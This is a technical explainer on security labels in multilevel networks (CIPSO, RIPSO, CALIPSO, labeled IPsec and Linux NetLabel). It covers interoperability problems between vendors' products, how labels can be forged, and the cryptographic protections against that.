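By 1995, vendors of multilevel systems largely agreed on the format of packet labels. CIPSO, FIPS 188 and the Defense Department's Common Security Label, a military standard from that year, had almost identical formats. But labeled hosts from different vendors still had trouble exchanging data. Their operating systems supported different numbers of categories and gave different meanings to the same numbers in a label. Routers between the hosts also often ignored labels or dropped the packets.

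Much of the evidence comes from the 1995 Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) study by Ross and colleagues. They based their technical comparisons on evaluation reports, published literature and conversations with vendors, not on connecting the products to each other. The study therefore shows where products were incompatible by design, but not how often connections failed in practice.

### Different numbers of categories

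The IDA study lists how many levels and categories each product supported. These are some of the entries:

| Product | Type | Levels | Categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini BLACKER | Network | 8 | 16 |
| HFSI Multics | Operating system | 8 | 18 |
| Unisys OS 1100/2200 | Operating system | 64 | 30 |
| TIS Trusted Xenix | Operating system | 255 | 64 |
| Sun Trusted Solaris | Operating system | 256 | 128 |
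| Harris CX/SX with LAN/SX | Network | 255 | 512 |
| Harris CX/SX | Operating system | 256 | 1,024 |
| IBM MVS/ESA | Operating system | 254 | 11,761 |
| SGI Trusted IRIX/B | Operating system | 256 | 65,536 |

Even Harris's own network product supported only half as many categories as its operating system. Ross and colleagues attribute the variety to the different security policies vendors had in mind. A customer with a small, fixed set of categories might prefer a product with small labels because it runs faster.

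Suppose an IBM mainframe sends a record at level 5 with category 5,000 to a Trusted Solaris host, and both use CIPSO with DOI 5.

1. A CIPSO bitmap stops at category 239, so the mainframe has to send a list (tag type 2). The option is 86 0C 00 00 00 05 02 06 00 05 13 88, where the last two bytes are 5,000 in hexadecimal.
2. Support for lists is optional. If the Sun host supports only bitmaps, it rejects the packet.
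3. If it supports lists, it looks for a local equivalent of category 5,000. Its internal labels are 17 bytes long, just enough for a one-byte level and one bit for each of 128 categories. The administrator must have assigned one of those bits, say number 37, to category 5,000.
4. If the table has that entry, the host labels the record (5, {37}). If not, it has to reject the packet.

A host can therefore handle high category numbers, but not more categories than it has bits. If the Sun host needs 100 of the mainframe's categories, its administrator can assign each one a bit. If it needs 200, at least 72 will be left without a bit.

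The administrator could make two categories share a bit, for example by translating both 5,000 and 5,001 to 37. This is safe only if everyone cleared for category 37 on the Sun host has permission for both original categories. Data going back to the mainframe would also need both categories, because the Sun host could no longer distinguish them. A record that left the mainframe with category 5,000 would return with 5,000 and 5,001, and some of the people who wrote it might no longer be able to read it.

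AT&T's System V/MLS and Harris's CX/SX could also distinguish at most 65,536 labels at once, because they used a 16-bit tag to point to each label. Their 1,024 categories allow far more combinations than that, so a server receiving data from many other hosts could in principle run out of tags even if it recognised every category.

Ross and colleagues suggested considering a minimum number of labels that every product would have to support. Without such a minimum, a buyer had to compare the products' label limits before connecting them.

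### The same number with different meanings

In the IDA study's example of two hosts that store TOP SECRET as 5 and as 61, neither host recognises the other's number. Each should reject the other's packets, so the administrators will at least notice the problem. A number that is valid on both hosts is more dangerous. SGI gives an example with two groups of computers:

| Level | Number in group A | Number in group B |
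| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclassified | 0 | 10 |
| Confidential | 10 | 20 |
| Secret | 20 | 30 |
| Top Secret | 30 | 40 |

If someone connects the two networks without a translation table, group B will treat group A's Secret data as Confidential. Group A will treat group B's Confidential data as Secret, and some people who need it will lose access. Only group A's Unclassified data and group B's Top Secret data have numbers that the other group doesn't use, so most packets will arrive normally but with the wrong label.

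CIPSO's DOI number should prevent hosts from misreading each other's labels, because groups that number their labels differently would have different DOIs. But Trusted IRIX supported only DOI 3, which SGI defined as whatever numbers the local label file contained. Two sites with different label files would both send DOI 3, so their hosts could not detect the mismatch. Trusted IRIX also dropped packets with any other DOI, so it could not exchange CIPSO packets with another vendor's host that used DOI 5.

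SGI advised administrators of multi-vendor networks to set every system to DOI 3, choose one set of labels and numbers, and edit every system's label database to match. This works if one organisation controls all the machines, but it would be much harder for two organisations that had already labeled their files.

Organisations that want to connect also need a place to look up what each other's label numbers mean. Participants at NIST's 1990 workshop wanted the institute to become the registration authority for security labels. Five years later, Ross and colleagues found that the Defense Department had put considerable effort into its Common Security Label but had no registry of the labels' meanings and no organisation responsible for one. They estimated that planning a registry and writing a user's guide would take eight staff-months.

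A mismatch with one machine can also stop traffic between others. Process Software's *IP Security Option* warns that if a host can't communicate with a Domain Name System (DNS) server, which translates host names into addresses, applications can't get the information they need to run. A payroll program and a file server could have matching labels and still fail to connect because the DNS server's label was wrong. The manual tells system managers to give all possible DNS servers the same RIPSO settings.

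Most of SGI's background network programs similarly had to run at the same label on every system, or they could not find each other. On Trusted IRIX that label was usually dblow, a special administrative label that only SGI's own packet option could carry. Other vendors' systems had no such label, and their administrators had to work out the lowest label from the system's configuration.

### What gets lost between unlike hosts

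A host can understand a label perfectly and still lack other information it needs. MaxSix, the vendors' shared networking software, could put different attributes in the packet header depending on the protocol:

| Packet protocol | Attributes it could carry |
| --- | --- |
| Unlabeled | None |
| RIPSO or DNSIX | Sensitivity label |
| CIPSO or msix 1.0 | Sensitivity label, information label, privileges, user ID, login user ID, group ID |
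| msix | The same six and the session ID |

Two MaxSix hosts on either side of a RIPSO router avoid this limit by sending the other attributes with TSIX, which the router ignores. If an administrator replaces one of them with another vendor's host that supports only RIPSO, packets still get through the router, but the two hosts can no longer exchange the session attributes.

The file server therefore no longer receives darius's user ID with his payroll request, so it has to use a default account for every request from that host. If the default is a guest account, darius can't open his own files. If the account is more powerful, everyone on the sending host gets its access. RIPSO's Basic option also has no field for FINANCE, so both hosts need a common format for the Extended option before they can safely exchange the data.

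CIPSO's standard tags contain only levels and categories, so MaxSix presumably used private tags for user IDs and privileges. Another vendor's CIPSO host would reject packets with those private tags unless its administrator had configured it to ignore the tags.

Auditing also suffered because, according to Oracle, hosts could exchange audit IDs, additional audit information and supplementary group IDs only if both used TSIX. If an attack passed through a CIPSO host on its way to a Trusted Solaris server, the server's log would not contain the attacker's original login identity. Investigators would have to match the two hosts' logs by time and address.

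File sharing could lose files' individual labels even when every packet had a label. The basic version of NFS, a common protocol for sharing files between Unix machines, does not support sensitivity labels, access control lists or privileges on files. SGI sent them in an NFS extension that the other host also had to support. On SecureWare's CMW+ system, an administrator could mount a file system that lacked security tags only at a single label, so every file on it had that label, regardless of its label on the server.

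### Routers that did not check labels

StJohns and colleagues wrote in 2009 that, as far as they knew, no commercial router had ever supported FIPS 188, which has the same packet format as CIPSO. The command reference for Cisco's IOS router software is consistent with this. Release 11.2 added the command ip security ignore-cipso, off by default, which makes the router forward a packet as if it had no CIPSO option. Cisco's list of security option commands has none for checking a CIPSO label against a range, so a Cisco router could forward CIPSO traffic but not enforce its labels.

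StJohns and colleagues blame CIPSO's format. Typical Ethernet speeds rose from 10 million to 1 billion bits per second between the 1990s and 2009. Routers generally need special chips to forward packets that fast, and a complicated packet format needs more circuitry. A chip must identify which type of tag the sender used before it can find a CIPSO label's categories.

RIPSO had better support, though how much better is unclear. StJohns and colleagues mention "some commercial IPv4 router products" in one passage and only one label-aware router in another. Cisco was certainly one of the suppliers, but Cisco describes its own support as "only minimally compliant" with Kent's specification. Its routers differed from that specification in several ways:

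- They accepted and produced only four-byte Basic options. A valid Unclassified label with no authority flags, 82 03 AB, is three bytes long. A label with two bytes of flags is five bytes long, and Kent required new implementations to support that length.
- They checked flags by range. The administrator specified which flags a packet must have and which others it may have. Kent's specification uses a list of exact combinations. An administrator who wanted to allow either SCI with NSA, or DOE alone, would have to make all three flags optional, and the router would then also accept NSA alone.
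- They rejected packets with Extended options by default. C. Douglas Brown of Sandia had expected in 1990 that routers could check the level and pass the Extended option along unchanged, leaving the hosts to check categories. On a Cisco router, this worked only after an administrator turned it on.

The order of the options could also matter. Cisco's guide describes a BLACKER device that required the security option to come first in the header. If a host put another option before it, the device would not accept the packet, even though the label was correct. Cisco added a command that moved the Basic option to the front.

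### Networks that drop IP options

Ordinary routers can block labeled traffic even if they have no label settings. Gont and colleagues described in 2014 how widely networks dropped packets with IP options, and current US military configuration rules still call for this in some places. STIG Viewer's *The Cisco PE switch must be configured to ignore or drop all* (2026) reproduces one such rule from the Defense Department's Security Technical Implementation Guides, for switches at the edge of a provider's network, where customers connect. STIG Viewer's *The Cisco PE router must be configured to ignore or drop all* (2025) has the same rule for routers.

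The reason is performance. These devices forward normal packets with fast, specialised hardware but send packets with options to a general-purpose processor. An attacker can overload that processor with a flood of packets with options.

The rules let administrators choose between ignoring options and dropping packets that carry them. If a device ignores the options, a labeled packet can continue to its destination, but the device doesn't check the label. If it drops the packets, labeled hosts on either side of it can't communicate. Unlabeled traffic between the same machines still works normally, so an ordinary ping, which has no options, won't reveal the problem.

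The Defense Department thus has both a packet label that depends on IP options and configuration rules that can stop that label from crossing a provider's network. The label and the rules can coexist if labeled packets stay on separate networks, or if a gateway encrypts each labeled packet and puts it inside an ordinary one. In the second case, the provider's routers can read only the outer header, which does not need a label option. The organisation's own gateways can check the inner label at each end.

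### Release rules that do not fit categories

Some organisations' rules are hard to express as levels and categories, no matter how many a host supports. One example is releasability, a formal decision to share information with another group. StJohns and colleagues describe two companies, ABC and XYZ, that form an alliance. ABC marks the documents it will share as COMPANY CONFIDENTIAL REL XYZ. XYZ's employees may read only those documents, while ABC's employees may read all of ABC's COMPANY CONFIDENTIAL material.

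A category normally restricts access, but the REL XYZ marking extends it. If ABC made REL XYZ an ordinary category, a person cleared for COMPANY CONFIDENTIAL REL XYZ could also read every COMPANY CONFIDENTIAL document without the marking, which is the opposite of what ABC wants.

Multilevel systems generally handle this by inverting the category's bit, as in FIPS 188's release group tag, so that 0 means a group may have the data. With one bit each for groups A, B, C and D, the labels look like this:

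| Marking | Bits for A, B, C, D |
| --- | --- |
| Not releasable | 1111 |
| Releasable to B | 1011 |
| Releasable to A and C | 0101 |
| Releasable to all four | 0000 |

This lets routers and hosts use their normal dominance check without information about which bits are inverted. Only the software that displays labels or lets people enter them needs that information.

The check goes wrong for people who belong to more than one group. StJohns and colleagues use the example of Jane Doe, a member of both A and B. On paper, she may read documents marked Releasable A, Releasable B or Releasable AB, provided that she has the right clearance. On the computer, with one bit for each group, her clearance is 00:

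| Document | Bits | Paper rule | Computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releasable A | 01 | Allowed | Denied |
| Releasable B | 10 | Allowed | Denied |
| Releasable AB | 00 | Allowed | Allowed |

A user's clearance dominates a document's label only if it has a 1 everywhere the label does. A user in both groups A and B has clearance 00, so she can read only documents labeled 00, which are marked Releasable AB. If she belonged only to A, her clearance would be 01 and she could also read documents marked Releasable A, so joining B reduces her access.

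Let P be the set of groups a person belongs to and R the set of groups that may have the document. The paper rule requires P and R to share at least one group. The computer's rule requires P ⊆ R, meaning that every group the person belongs to may have the document. The rules agree for anyone in exactly one group.

Some organisations work around this by giving each user several clearances, such as one for A and another for B, which requires an operating system that supports more than one clearance per user. According to StJohns and colleagues, users find the arrangement tolerable but not ideal. Several large networks had used it for years, and its errors normally deny access instead of granting it.

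The same rule can produce different results on hosts from different vendors. A host that uses FIPS 188's separate tag for release groups would let Jane read a document marked Releasable A, because she needs to belong to only one of the groups. A host that treats releasability as inverted categories would refuse her access.

Missing bits are another risk. CIPSO senders omit trailing zero bytes from a bitmap, so a receiver treats missing bits as 0, which under this scheme means releasable. If an organisation assigns an unused bit to a new partner, all its existing documents become releasable to that partner unless it first sets the bit to 1 in their labels. For RIPSO's Extended option, Cisco's routers let the administrator choose whether unsent bits count as 0 or 1, so two devices with different settings could read the same short label in opposite ways.

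The Defense Department was also considering a more fundamental change, its Goal Security Architecture, which would have replaced dominance with "information domains", each with its own members, data and rules. A member of a domain for TOP SECRET NATO data would not automatically have access to a separate domain for SECRET NATO data. Ross and colleagues reported that a March 1995 memorandum required new systems to conform to a framework that included this architecture. They expected that the effort to promote labeled products would have to start over. However, dominance survived, and StJohns and colleagues based their 2009 specification on it.

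### Arrangements that worked

Labeled networks worked best when one organisation controlled everything on them. StJohns and colleagues describe a typical deployment in which everyone with access to an unencrypted link is cleared for all the data on it, and the computers are in guarded rooms or buildings. They knew of no such network that used commercial firewalls or devices that rewrite addresses, so there was less equipment to interfere with labels. The organisation could also give every host the same label table and choose routers that accepted the hosts' packets.

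Products from different vendors could work together if they supported several protocols. A MaxSix host, for example, could use RIPSO with one remote host and CIPSO with another. According to Oracle, Trusted Solaris 8 could use RIPSO with three of its remote host types. Cisco's guide gives settings for connecting Hewlett-Packard's multilevel workstations through Cisco routers with DNSIX. Each interface needs two commands, one to set the label range and one to allow Extended options.

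This required more administration. Ross and colleagues list eight steps for setting up MaxSix to communicate with a remote host, from entering its address and label range to choosing default attributes and limiting its privileges. A mistake in any of these could block traffic or give the remote host too much access.

Organisations with different DOIs could connect through a gateway that translated labels. For CALIPSO, StJohns and colleagues kept the rule from *Son of IPSO* that the owners of both DOIs must first agree on a table of equivalent labels. The gateway must drop any packet whose label has no equivalent, without sending an error message. If it changes DOI X to DOI Y in one direction, it should also change Y back to X for replies.

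The translation table need not cover every label, so two organisations can begin with the few they need to share. Translating a label must not change how the data is protected. If SECRET in one organisation has no equivalent in the other, the owners have to leave it out of the table or agree on new rules for handling it.

StJohns and colleagues also require every CALIPSO system to support at least two DOIs at once. Experience with earlier systems had shown that a network could not otherwise change DOIs without an interruption, because some hosts would switch before others. An organisation with very many categories could also divide them between two DOIs to shorten the labels in its packets.

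According to Ross and colleagues, vendors strongly supported standards for labels on the network but were much less willing to accept them inside the host. Their hosts needed a common packet format to exchange data, whereas the internal format affected the speed of each vendor's own products. Sybase's database server, for example, converted Trusted Solaris's 17-byte labels to four-byte numbers and cached the results of comparisons. SecureWare used 32-bit tags in its operating system but wrote labels to backup tapes as readable text.

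Ross and colleagues recommended leaving vendors free to make such choices, with possible exceptions for the readable form of labels and a minimum label capacity. This freedom kept products fast, but every host still had to translate correctly between its internal labels and network labels. The small market gave vendors little reason to do more. After ten years of government promotion, Ross and colleagues found very few labeled products and relatively few customers using them.

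## Protecting a label against forgery and alteration

RIPSO and CIPSO give the receiver no way to check who wrote a label or whether someone changed it in transit, so two hosts can agree on every number in a label and still apply the wrong one. Both options assume that every labeling machine and every wire is trustworthy. In his RIPSO specification, Kent acknowledges that the options have only the IP checksum to protect a label in transit. Anyone who sends labeled packets through a hostile network has to protect them by other means.

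StJohns and colleagues intend CALIPSO only for networks where the official who approves the system accepts the risk of an attack on the labels. Organisations try to keep that risk low with physical security. Equipment that enters the guarded rooms typically never leaves, and administrators have often removed or disabled the computers' USB ports. But Atkinson (1995) wrote in *Security Architecture for the Internet Protocol* that trusted systems, which should always be trustworthy, often are not in practice.

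### One label, changed from high to low

The small company's payroll record has the label SECRET FINANCE, or (5, {3}). Its CIPSO option is 86 0B 00 00 00 05 01 05 00 05 10, where the last two bytes are the level and the category bitmap. An intruder with access to the cable could change those two bytes to 02 00, which would make the label (2, no categories).

If the interfaces on the route accept labels from (2, no categories) to (5, {3, 17}), both the old label and the new one pass the range checks. A router may then forward the record onto a network approved only for level 2. The receiving kernel saves the record, with no sign that it was ever SECRET, in a file labeled (2, no categories), which any process at level 2 or above can read.

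The IP header checksum doesn't stop an intruder from altering a label, because anyone can recalculate it without a key. It is a sum of the 16-bit words in the header, and every router updates it after lowering the packet's remaining hop count. The IPv6 header has no checksum, but the CALIPSO option includes its own. StJohns and colleagues meant it only to catch accidental damage, and an intruder can recalculate it too.

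An intruder needs to change only one label to attack a single UDP message. A TCP connection is harder to attack because the label is part of the connection's identity, so the intruder would have to change the label on every packet, starting with the first, and change the labels on the replies back.

An attacker can also benefit from raising a label. A rogue machine could send the file server a request labeled (5, {3}). If no other check stops it, the server will treat the request as coming from a process cleared for FINANCE and send back the payroll.

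A dishonest multilevel host can label the payroll record (2, no categories) before sending it, so it doesn't need to alter anything on the wire. The range checks limit which false labels it can use, but they can't detect one within the range.

### Authenticating the label with the packet

Housley wrote that a label should be bound to its data, and that networks generally do this with a service that detects changes to either. IPsec, a group of protocols that add cryptography to IP, provides this service for IP packets.

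Two systems that use IPsec first set up a security association, a one-way agreement on an algorithm, a secret key and other settings, so traffic in both directions needs two associations. Each protected packet contains a Security Parameters Index (SPI), a number the receiver uses to look up the right association.

One of the IPsec protocols, the Authentication Header (AH), protects the payroll record's label like this:

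1. The sending kernel writes the CIPSO option into the IP header as usual.
2. For the calculation, it treats as zero the fields that routers change, such as the hop count and the IP checksum.
3. It uses the secret key to compute a check value over the rest of the header, the label and the data.
4. It puts this value in the AH, which goes after the IP header and its options and so doesn't use any of their 40 bytes.
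5. The receiving kernel repeats the calculation with its copy of the key and drops the packet if the values differ.

If an intruder changes 05 10 to 02 00, the check value in the packet won't match the one the receiver computes, and the intruder can't compute the correct one without the key. AH also numbers the packets, so a receiver that checks the numbers will reject a packet that someone recorded and sent again. With a 12-byte check value, AH adds 24 bytes to each packet.

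An integrity check protects a label only if the calculation includes it. *IP Authentication Header* (Kent, 2005) lists the RIPSO options and CIPSO among the options that the Authentication Header (AH) covers. In IPv6, one bit in an option's type number determines whether AH covers the option's contents, and the bit in CALIPSO's number has the value that includes them.

Atkinson's 1995 rule was that AH should always accompany an explicit label. By 2009 the requirement was weaker, in that every CALIPSO product must support AH but the administrator decides whether to use it.

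One reason to leave AH off is that it detects any change to the label, including a legitimate one. If a gateway inserts, removes or translates a label, the packet fails the receiver's check. This rules out, at least in their simple form, two common arrangements in which gateways write and remove labels for single-level hosts or translate labels between two domains of interpretation. If policy requires a change that AH prevents, StJohns and colleagues tell the gateway to drop the packet. The gateway should also send the sender an error message, although CALIPSO forbids replies to many other label errors because the replies could leak information.

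A gateway can avoid the conflict by being an endpoint of the association. *Security Architecture for IP* (Kent and Atkinson, 1998) lets a gateway create associations for the multilevel systems behind it. The gateway can then add a label to a packet before authenticating it. To translate a label, it could receive the packet under one association, check it, change the label, and send it on under another. The receiver then has proof only of what the gateway sent, and the label is unprotected between the original host and the gateway. Atkinson discouraged leaving AH to gateways for general use and wanted it to run from the original sender to the final destination.

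### Encrypting the packet

AH leaves both the data and the label readable, and a readable label helps an eavesdropper pick out the most valuable packets. The other main IPsec protocol, the Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP), encrypts data and can also detect changes to it. Its effect on the label depends on the mode.

In transport mode, ESP protects what follows the IP header but not the header itself. An intruder can't read the payroll record on the wire, but can still read and change the CIPSO option in its header. The receiver's ESP check will succeed because the encrypted part is intact, and the kernel will decrypt the record and give it the false label.

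In tunnel mode, ESP encrypts the whole original packet, including its header and label, and puts it inside a new packet. This protects the label but hides it from routers, so a gateway can write a second label in the outer header for them to use. StJohns and colleagues allow this outer label to differ from the inner one if ESP encrypts the inner packet and local policy permits it. Without encryption, the two labels must mean the same thing, so a gateway may not put an unencrypted SECRET packet inside one labeled UNCLASSIFIED.

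| Protection | Is the data hidden? | Can the receiver detect a changed label? | Can routers read the label? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No | Yes |
| AH | No | Yes | Yes |
| ESP, transport mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| ESP, transport mode, with AH | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ESP, tunnel mode | Yes | Yes, for the inner label | Only an outer label, if there is one |

The two tunnel endpoints are often gateways, so encrypted packets can cross the public Internet between two labeled networks, but the label is exposed inside each network.

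### Which devices need the key

A router can read a label next to an AH without any key, but it needs the key to tell whether the label is genuine. Suppose only the two hosts have the key, and an intruder changes the payroll record's label before it reaches a router between them. The file server will detect the change and drop the packet, but by then the router may have sent the record across a network that isn't approved for it, where anyone listening could have read it.

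To prevent this, the second router would itself have to verify the packet. AH normally uses a symmetric algorithm, in which the same key creates and verifies the check value, so any router that can verify the payroll host's labels can also forge them. StJohns and colleagues expect some gateways to hold such keys and point out that the organisation must then trust every device that has one.

The number of keys also grows quickly. If 50 hosts all communicate with each other, they need at least 50 × 49 = 2,450 one-way associations, and a router between them might need the key for each one. An intruder who broke into that router could impersonate any host on the network.

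Routes change, so the routers on every backup path would need the keys too. Kent describes a similar problem with Router Alert, an IP option that every router on the path has to process. To check AH on these packets, each router would have to be a member of the security association, which is difficult when the sender doesn't fix the path in advance. Including every router also required group techniques that weren't available in 2005.

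Fragmentation also makes it hard for a router to verify the label. The sender computes the check value before splitting a large packet into fragments, and the receiver verifies it after putting them back together. A router would have to collect all the fragments first, and some might have taken another path.

An asymmetric algorithm would remove the risk of forgery by routers. The sender would sign each packet with a private key, and routers would verify the signature with a public key, which can't create signatures. But the signatures would make packets larger. Atkinson mentions RSA as a possible algorithm, and an RSA signature with a 2,048-bit key takes 256 bytes, more than ten times the size of a whole AH with a 12-byte check value. Computing a signature for every packet would also slow the sender.

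Organisations can instead protect each exposed link separately. StJohns and colleagues describe using approved encryption devices at both ends of an external link to encrypt everything that crosses it. Routers then need no keys from the hosts and can still read, check and translate labels. But the routers have to trust each other and the hosts, so this method protects only against intruders on those links.

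### Putting the label in the association

If only the two end hosts need the label, they can leave it out of the packets. In labeled IPsec, each security association has a label, and the receiving kernel applies that label to everything that arrives through the association. This is implicit labeling with a cryptographic key in place of a separate wire.

For the payroll record, the sending kernel looks for an association labeled (5, {3}) with the file server. It protects the packet with that association's key and writes the association's SPI in the packet. The file server looks up the SPI and finds both the key and the label. An intruder could replace the SPI with that of an association for level 2, but the server would then use the wrong key and the check would fail.

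This idea dates from the start of IPsec. Atkinson required multilevel systems to record the sensitivity level of the data in each association. Three years later, Kent and Atkinson required such a system to choose the association for outgoing data by the data's sensitivity. The receiving system had to keep the data linked to the association's sensitivity so that it could later decide which programs could receive it. Sensitivity could also determine how strong the algorithm and key had to be.

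However, each product could use its own format for the sensitivity information, so this part of the design had the same weakness as labels inside hosts. To simplify the design, a 2005 revision of the IPsec architecture stopped using sensitivity to decide which packets may use an association.

### Negotiating a label under RFC 9478

*Labeled IPsec Traffic Selector Support for the Internet Key Exchange Protocol* (Wouters and Prasad, 2023) defines a common way to negotiate the label. It was published as RFC 9478 and is a Proposed Standard, a status CIPSO never reached.

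Wouters and Prasad extended IKEv2, the protocol two systems use to authenticate each other and set up IPsec associations. IKEv2 already let the systems agree on traffic selectors, which limit an association to certain addresses, protocols and ports. The extension adds a selector of type 10 for the label. It consists of a type byte, a reserved byte, two bytes for the length of the whole selector, and the label.

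If the two hosts write (5, {3}) as the text s5:c3, the selector is 0A 00 00 09 73 35 3A 63 33 in hexadecimal. The length is nine bytes, four for the fields at the start and five for the text.

A two-byte length allows a label of up to 65,531 bytes, so a bitmap of 1,024 categories fits easily. The label can have any format because IKEv2 software doesn't have to interpret it. It could be an SELinux label, which describes a program by identity, role and type. The selector has no field for a domain of interpretation, so administrators have to make sure that both hosts interpret labels the same way.

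The negotiation for the payroll program could go like this:

1. The payroll host, as the initiator, sends the address ranges it wants to use and every label it would accept for them, such as (5, {3}) and (3, {3}).
2. The file server, as the responder, may narrow the address ranges. It must choose exactly one of the labels.
3. The server returns the ranges and the chosen label, say (5, {3}).
4. Both hosts install a pair of associations with that label, one for each direction.

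The payroll host has to negotiate another pair to send data labeled (3, {3}) as well. The label must match exactly, with no wildcards or ranges, and an empty label doesn't stand for "any label". The server can't accept (5, {3}) just because it has a rule for a label that dominates it.

Wouters and Prasad give an example with two networks and two labels on the initiator's side, where the responder accepts one network and the first label. If each network is allowed to use only one of the labels, the initiator must not offer them together, because the responder could choose a forbidden pair. It has to run two negotiations instead. The format also allows different labels for the two ends of an association, so an initiator that can't handle this should offer one label at a time.

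Under RFC 9478, a label selector must come with an address selector, and the responder aborts the exchange if it gets only label selectors. If the responder's answer has no label, an initiator that treats the label as optional sets up the association without one. An initiator that requires the label doesn't use the association and tells the responder to delete its half. The RFC doesn't list any products that support it, so administrators who rely on labels should make them compulsory and test how their own products handle an answer without a label.

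If a packet matches a rule in every respect except its label, IPsec treats it as not matching. If no other rule applies, the packet may leave the host unencrypted. For example, if the only association was for (5, {3}), a program running at (5, {17}) could send R&D designs to the file server unencrypted. Wouters and Prasad assume that either the operating system stops such packets earlier or IPsec has a rule to discard them.

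### Routers, packets and associations

Here is how the two approaches compare for the small company, assuming that the hosts use CIPSO with AH in one case and labeled IPsec with ESP in the other:

| | CIPSO with AH | Labeled IPsec with ESP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can routers read the label? | Yes | No |
| Label bytes in each SECRET FINANCE packet | 12, with padding | 0 |
| Space for the label | At most 40 bytes, including the option's own fields | 65,531 bytes |
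| One-way associations for two hosts with 32 labels | 2, if one pair serves all labels | 64 |

Labeled IPsec packets have no IP option, so networks that drop packets with options don't block them for that reason. But without a label in the packet, routers can't keep SECRET packets off a network approved only for lower levels. StJohns and colleagues, who defined CALIPSO, recall that IPv6's designers expected IPsec to make packet labels unnecessary. One reason they gave for defining CALIPSO anyway was that routers and guards (gateways that enforce a security policy) needed to make decisions about individual packets.

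Both methods require cryptographic work for every packet. Kent and Atkinson expected software to be fast enough for many hosts but thought gateways might need special hardware. Labeled IPsec also has to negotiate each security association, so the first packet under a new label has to wait, and TCP may resend its opening packet before the negotiation finishes.

The number of associations could become a problem on large networks. If 50 hosts all communicate under 32 labels, they need up to 50 × 49 × 32 = 78,400 one-way associations, and each host has to track 3,136 of them. The real number would usually be lower, because few pairs of hosts use every label. The company with a handful of labels would hardly notice, but a site with hundreds of category combinations might.

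A network can use both methods together. Routers use the packet label to make decisions, and the receiving host can compare it with the association's label, which is reliable. StJohns and colleagues require the two labels to have the same meaning. If ESP doesn't protect the packet label, an intruder can still change it and cause a router to make the wrong decision, but the receiver can detect the mismatch.

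### A compromised host with valid keys

AH and ESP prove that a packet came from a system with the right key, but not that the label fits the data. An intruder who takes control of the payroll host's kernel can read the SECRET FINANCE record, label it (2, no categories) and authenticate the packet correctly. With labeled IPsec, the intruder can send the record through the association for level 2. The file server's checks succeed in both cases.

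The label can also be wrong without an attack. In Housley's example, a host with poor buffer management accidentally appends highly sensitive data to a message fit for public release. AH would then protect the wrong label all the way to the receiver.

Keys limit what a compromised host can claim. If the file server agrees to negotiate only level 2 with a certain machine, that machine can't set up an association for (5, {3}) to request the payroll. This limit is weaker if several machines share a key, because the key then shows only that one of them sent the packet. Atkinson points this out for messages to a group.

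A host can still put any label it is allowed to use on any data it holds. An organisation that doesn't trust a host to label data correctly has to treat it as single-level.

### Flaws in the code that reads labels

A kernel has to read a label before it can check it, and a mistake in that code can let an attacker crash the machine. CIPSO's variable lengths and several tag types give programmers more cases to get right. Official vulnerability records describe four flaws in Linux's CIPSO code:

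- NVD's *CVE-2013-0310* (2013), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a crash in the code that validates CIPSO options. A local user could cause it in versions before 3.4.8, possibly with other effects.
- Debian's *CVE-2013-7470* describes a different flaw in validation, which could put the kernel in an endless loop in versions before 3.11.7. It affected kernels built without NetLabel, the part of Linux that handles packet labels.
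- NVD's *CVE-2018-10938* (2018) describes an endless loop that a remote attacker could cause with a single packet. It affected kernels from 4.0 to test versions of 4.13, but only with certain settings that are not the default.
- NVD's *CVE-2020-10711* describes a crash during the conversion of a CIPSO category bitmap into SELinux's own format. A remote user could cause it because the kernel recorded that a bitmap was present when there was none.

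The main effect of all four was to crash the machine. None of the records describes a packet that got past the checks with a false label. A crash can still be serious on a labeled network, where one multilevel host may route traffic for many others.

CALIPSO has a simpler format, but its code has had such flaws too. NVD's *CVE-2025-22063* and GCVE's *CVE-2025-71085* (2026) describe kernel crashes in Linux's CALIPSO support. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53238* (2026) describes a missing length check in NetLabel's settings for unlabeled hosts, which are separate from the code that reads packets.

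AH may not protect against malformed labels, because the IP options come before the AH in a packet and a kernel can parse a malformed option before verifying the check value. Administrators have to install the corrected kernels. They can also reduce the risk from outside by dropping packets with IP options at the edge of the labeled network.

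## Labeled networking on Linux, Solaris and IPv6

Linux can send and check labeled packets using NetLabel, a layer that Paul Moore wrote at Hewlett-Packard and that has been part of the kernel since version 2.6.19. In current kernels, NetLabel supports CIPSO on IPv4 and CALIPSO on IPv6. Solaris Trusted Extensions also uses CIPSO, so the two systems can in principle share a labeled network.

Administrators configure NetLabel with the netlabelctl command. Its manual page, Debian's *netlabelctl*, covers CIPSO, CALIPSO and unlabeled traffic but not RIPSO, so a Linux host needs other software to join a RIPSO network. Distributions still package the command, and ManKier's *Package netlabel_tools* lists version 0.30.0.

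### From socket to packet and back

NetLabel handles the packet format. A security module, which is a part of the kernel that enforces access rules, decides who may have the data. SELinux and Smack are the two modules that use NetLabel.

SELinux gives every process a context with four parts: a user, a role, a type and a level. The payroll program's context might be system_u:system_r:payroll_t:s5:c3, where s5 is SECRET and c3 is FINANCE. Here is how its label gets to another Linux host, based mainly on Moore (2006), in *NetLabel CIPSO/IPv4 Protocol Engine*, and the kernel's source code:

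1. The program opens a socket, and SELinux gives the socket a label.
2. NetLabel looks up the protocol and DOI that the administrator has assigned to the program's type and the destination address.
3. The kernel writes the CIPSO option, 86 0B 00 00 00 05 01 05 00 05 10, and attaches it to the socket. Every packet that leaves through the socket then has this option, so the kernel does not have to encode the label again for each one.
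4. On the receiving host, the IP layer checks that it knows the DOI, that the DOI's definition lists this tag type, and that the lengths and values are valid.
5. SELinux asks NetLabel for the label. NetLabel first searches a cache of options it has already decoded, and decodes the option only if it isn't there.
6. SELinux checks the decoded label against its policy and either delivers the packet or drops it.

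Step 6 can involve four separate checks. Moore (2008), in *Introduction to Labeled Networking on Linux*, lists them for packets addressed to the host itself:

- May traffic with this label enter through this network interface?
- May it come from this source address?
- May this socket receive it?
- May this socket receive traffic with the packet's "secmark", a second label that the host's own firewall rules assign?

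The first two checks serve the same purpose as the label ranges in the CIPSO draft, but the administrator writes them as SELinux policy instead of setting a minimum and maximum label for each interface. SELinux also checks forwarded packets, so a Linux host can act as a label-aware gateway. SELinux turns on the network checks only when the configuration needs them.

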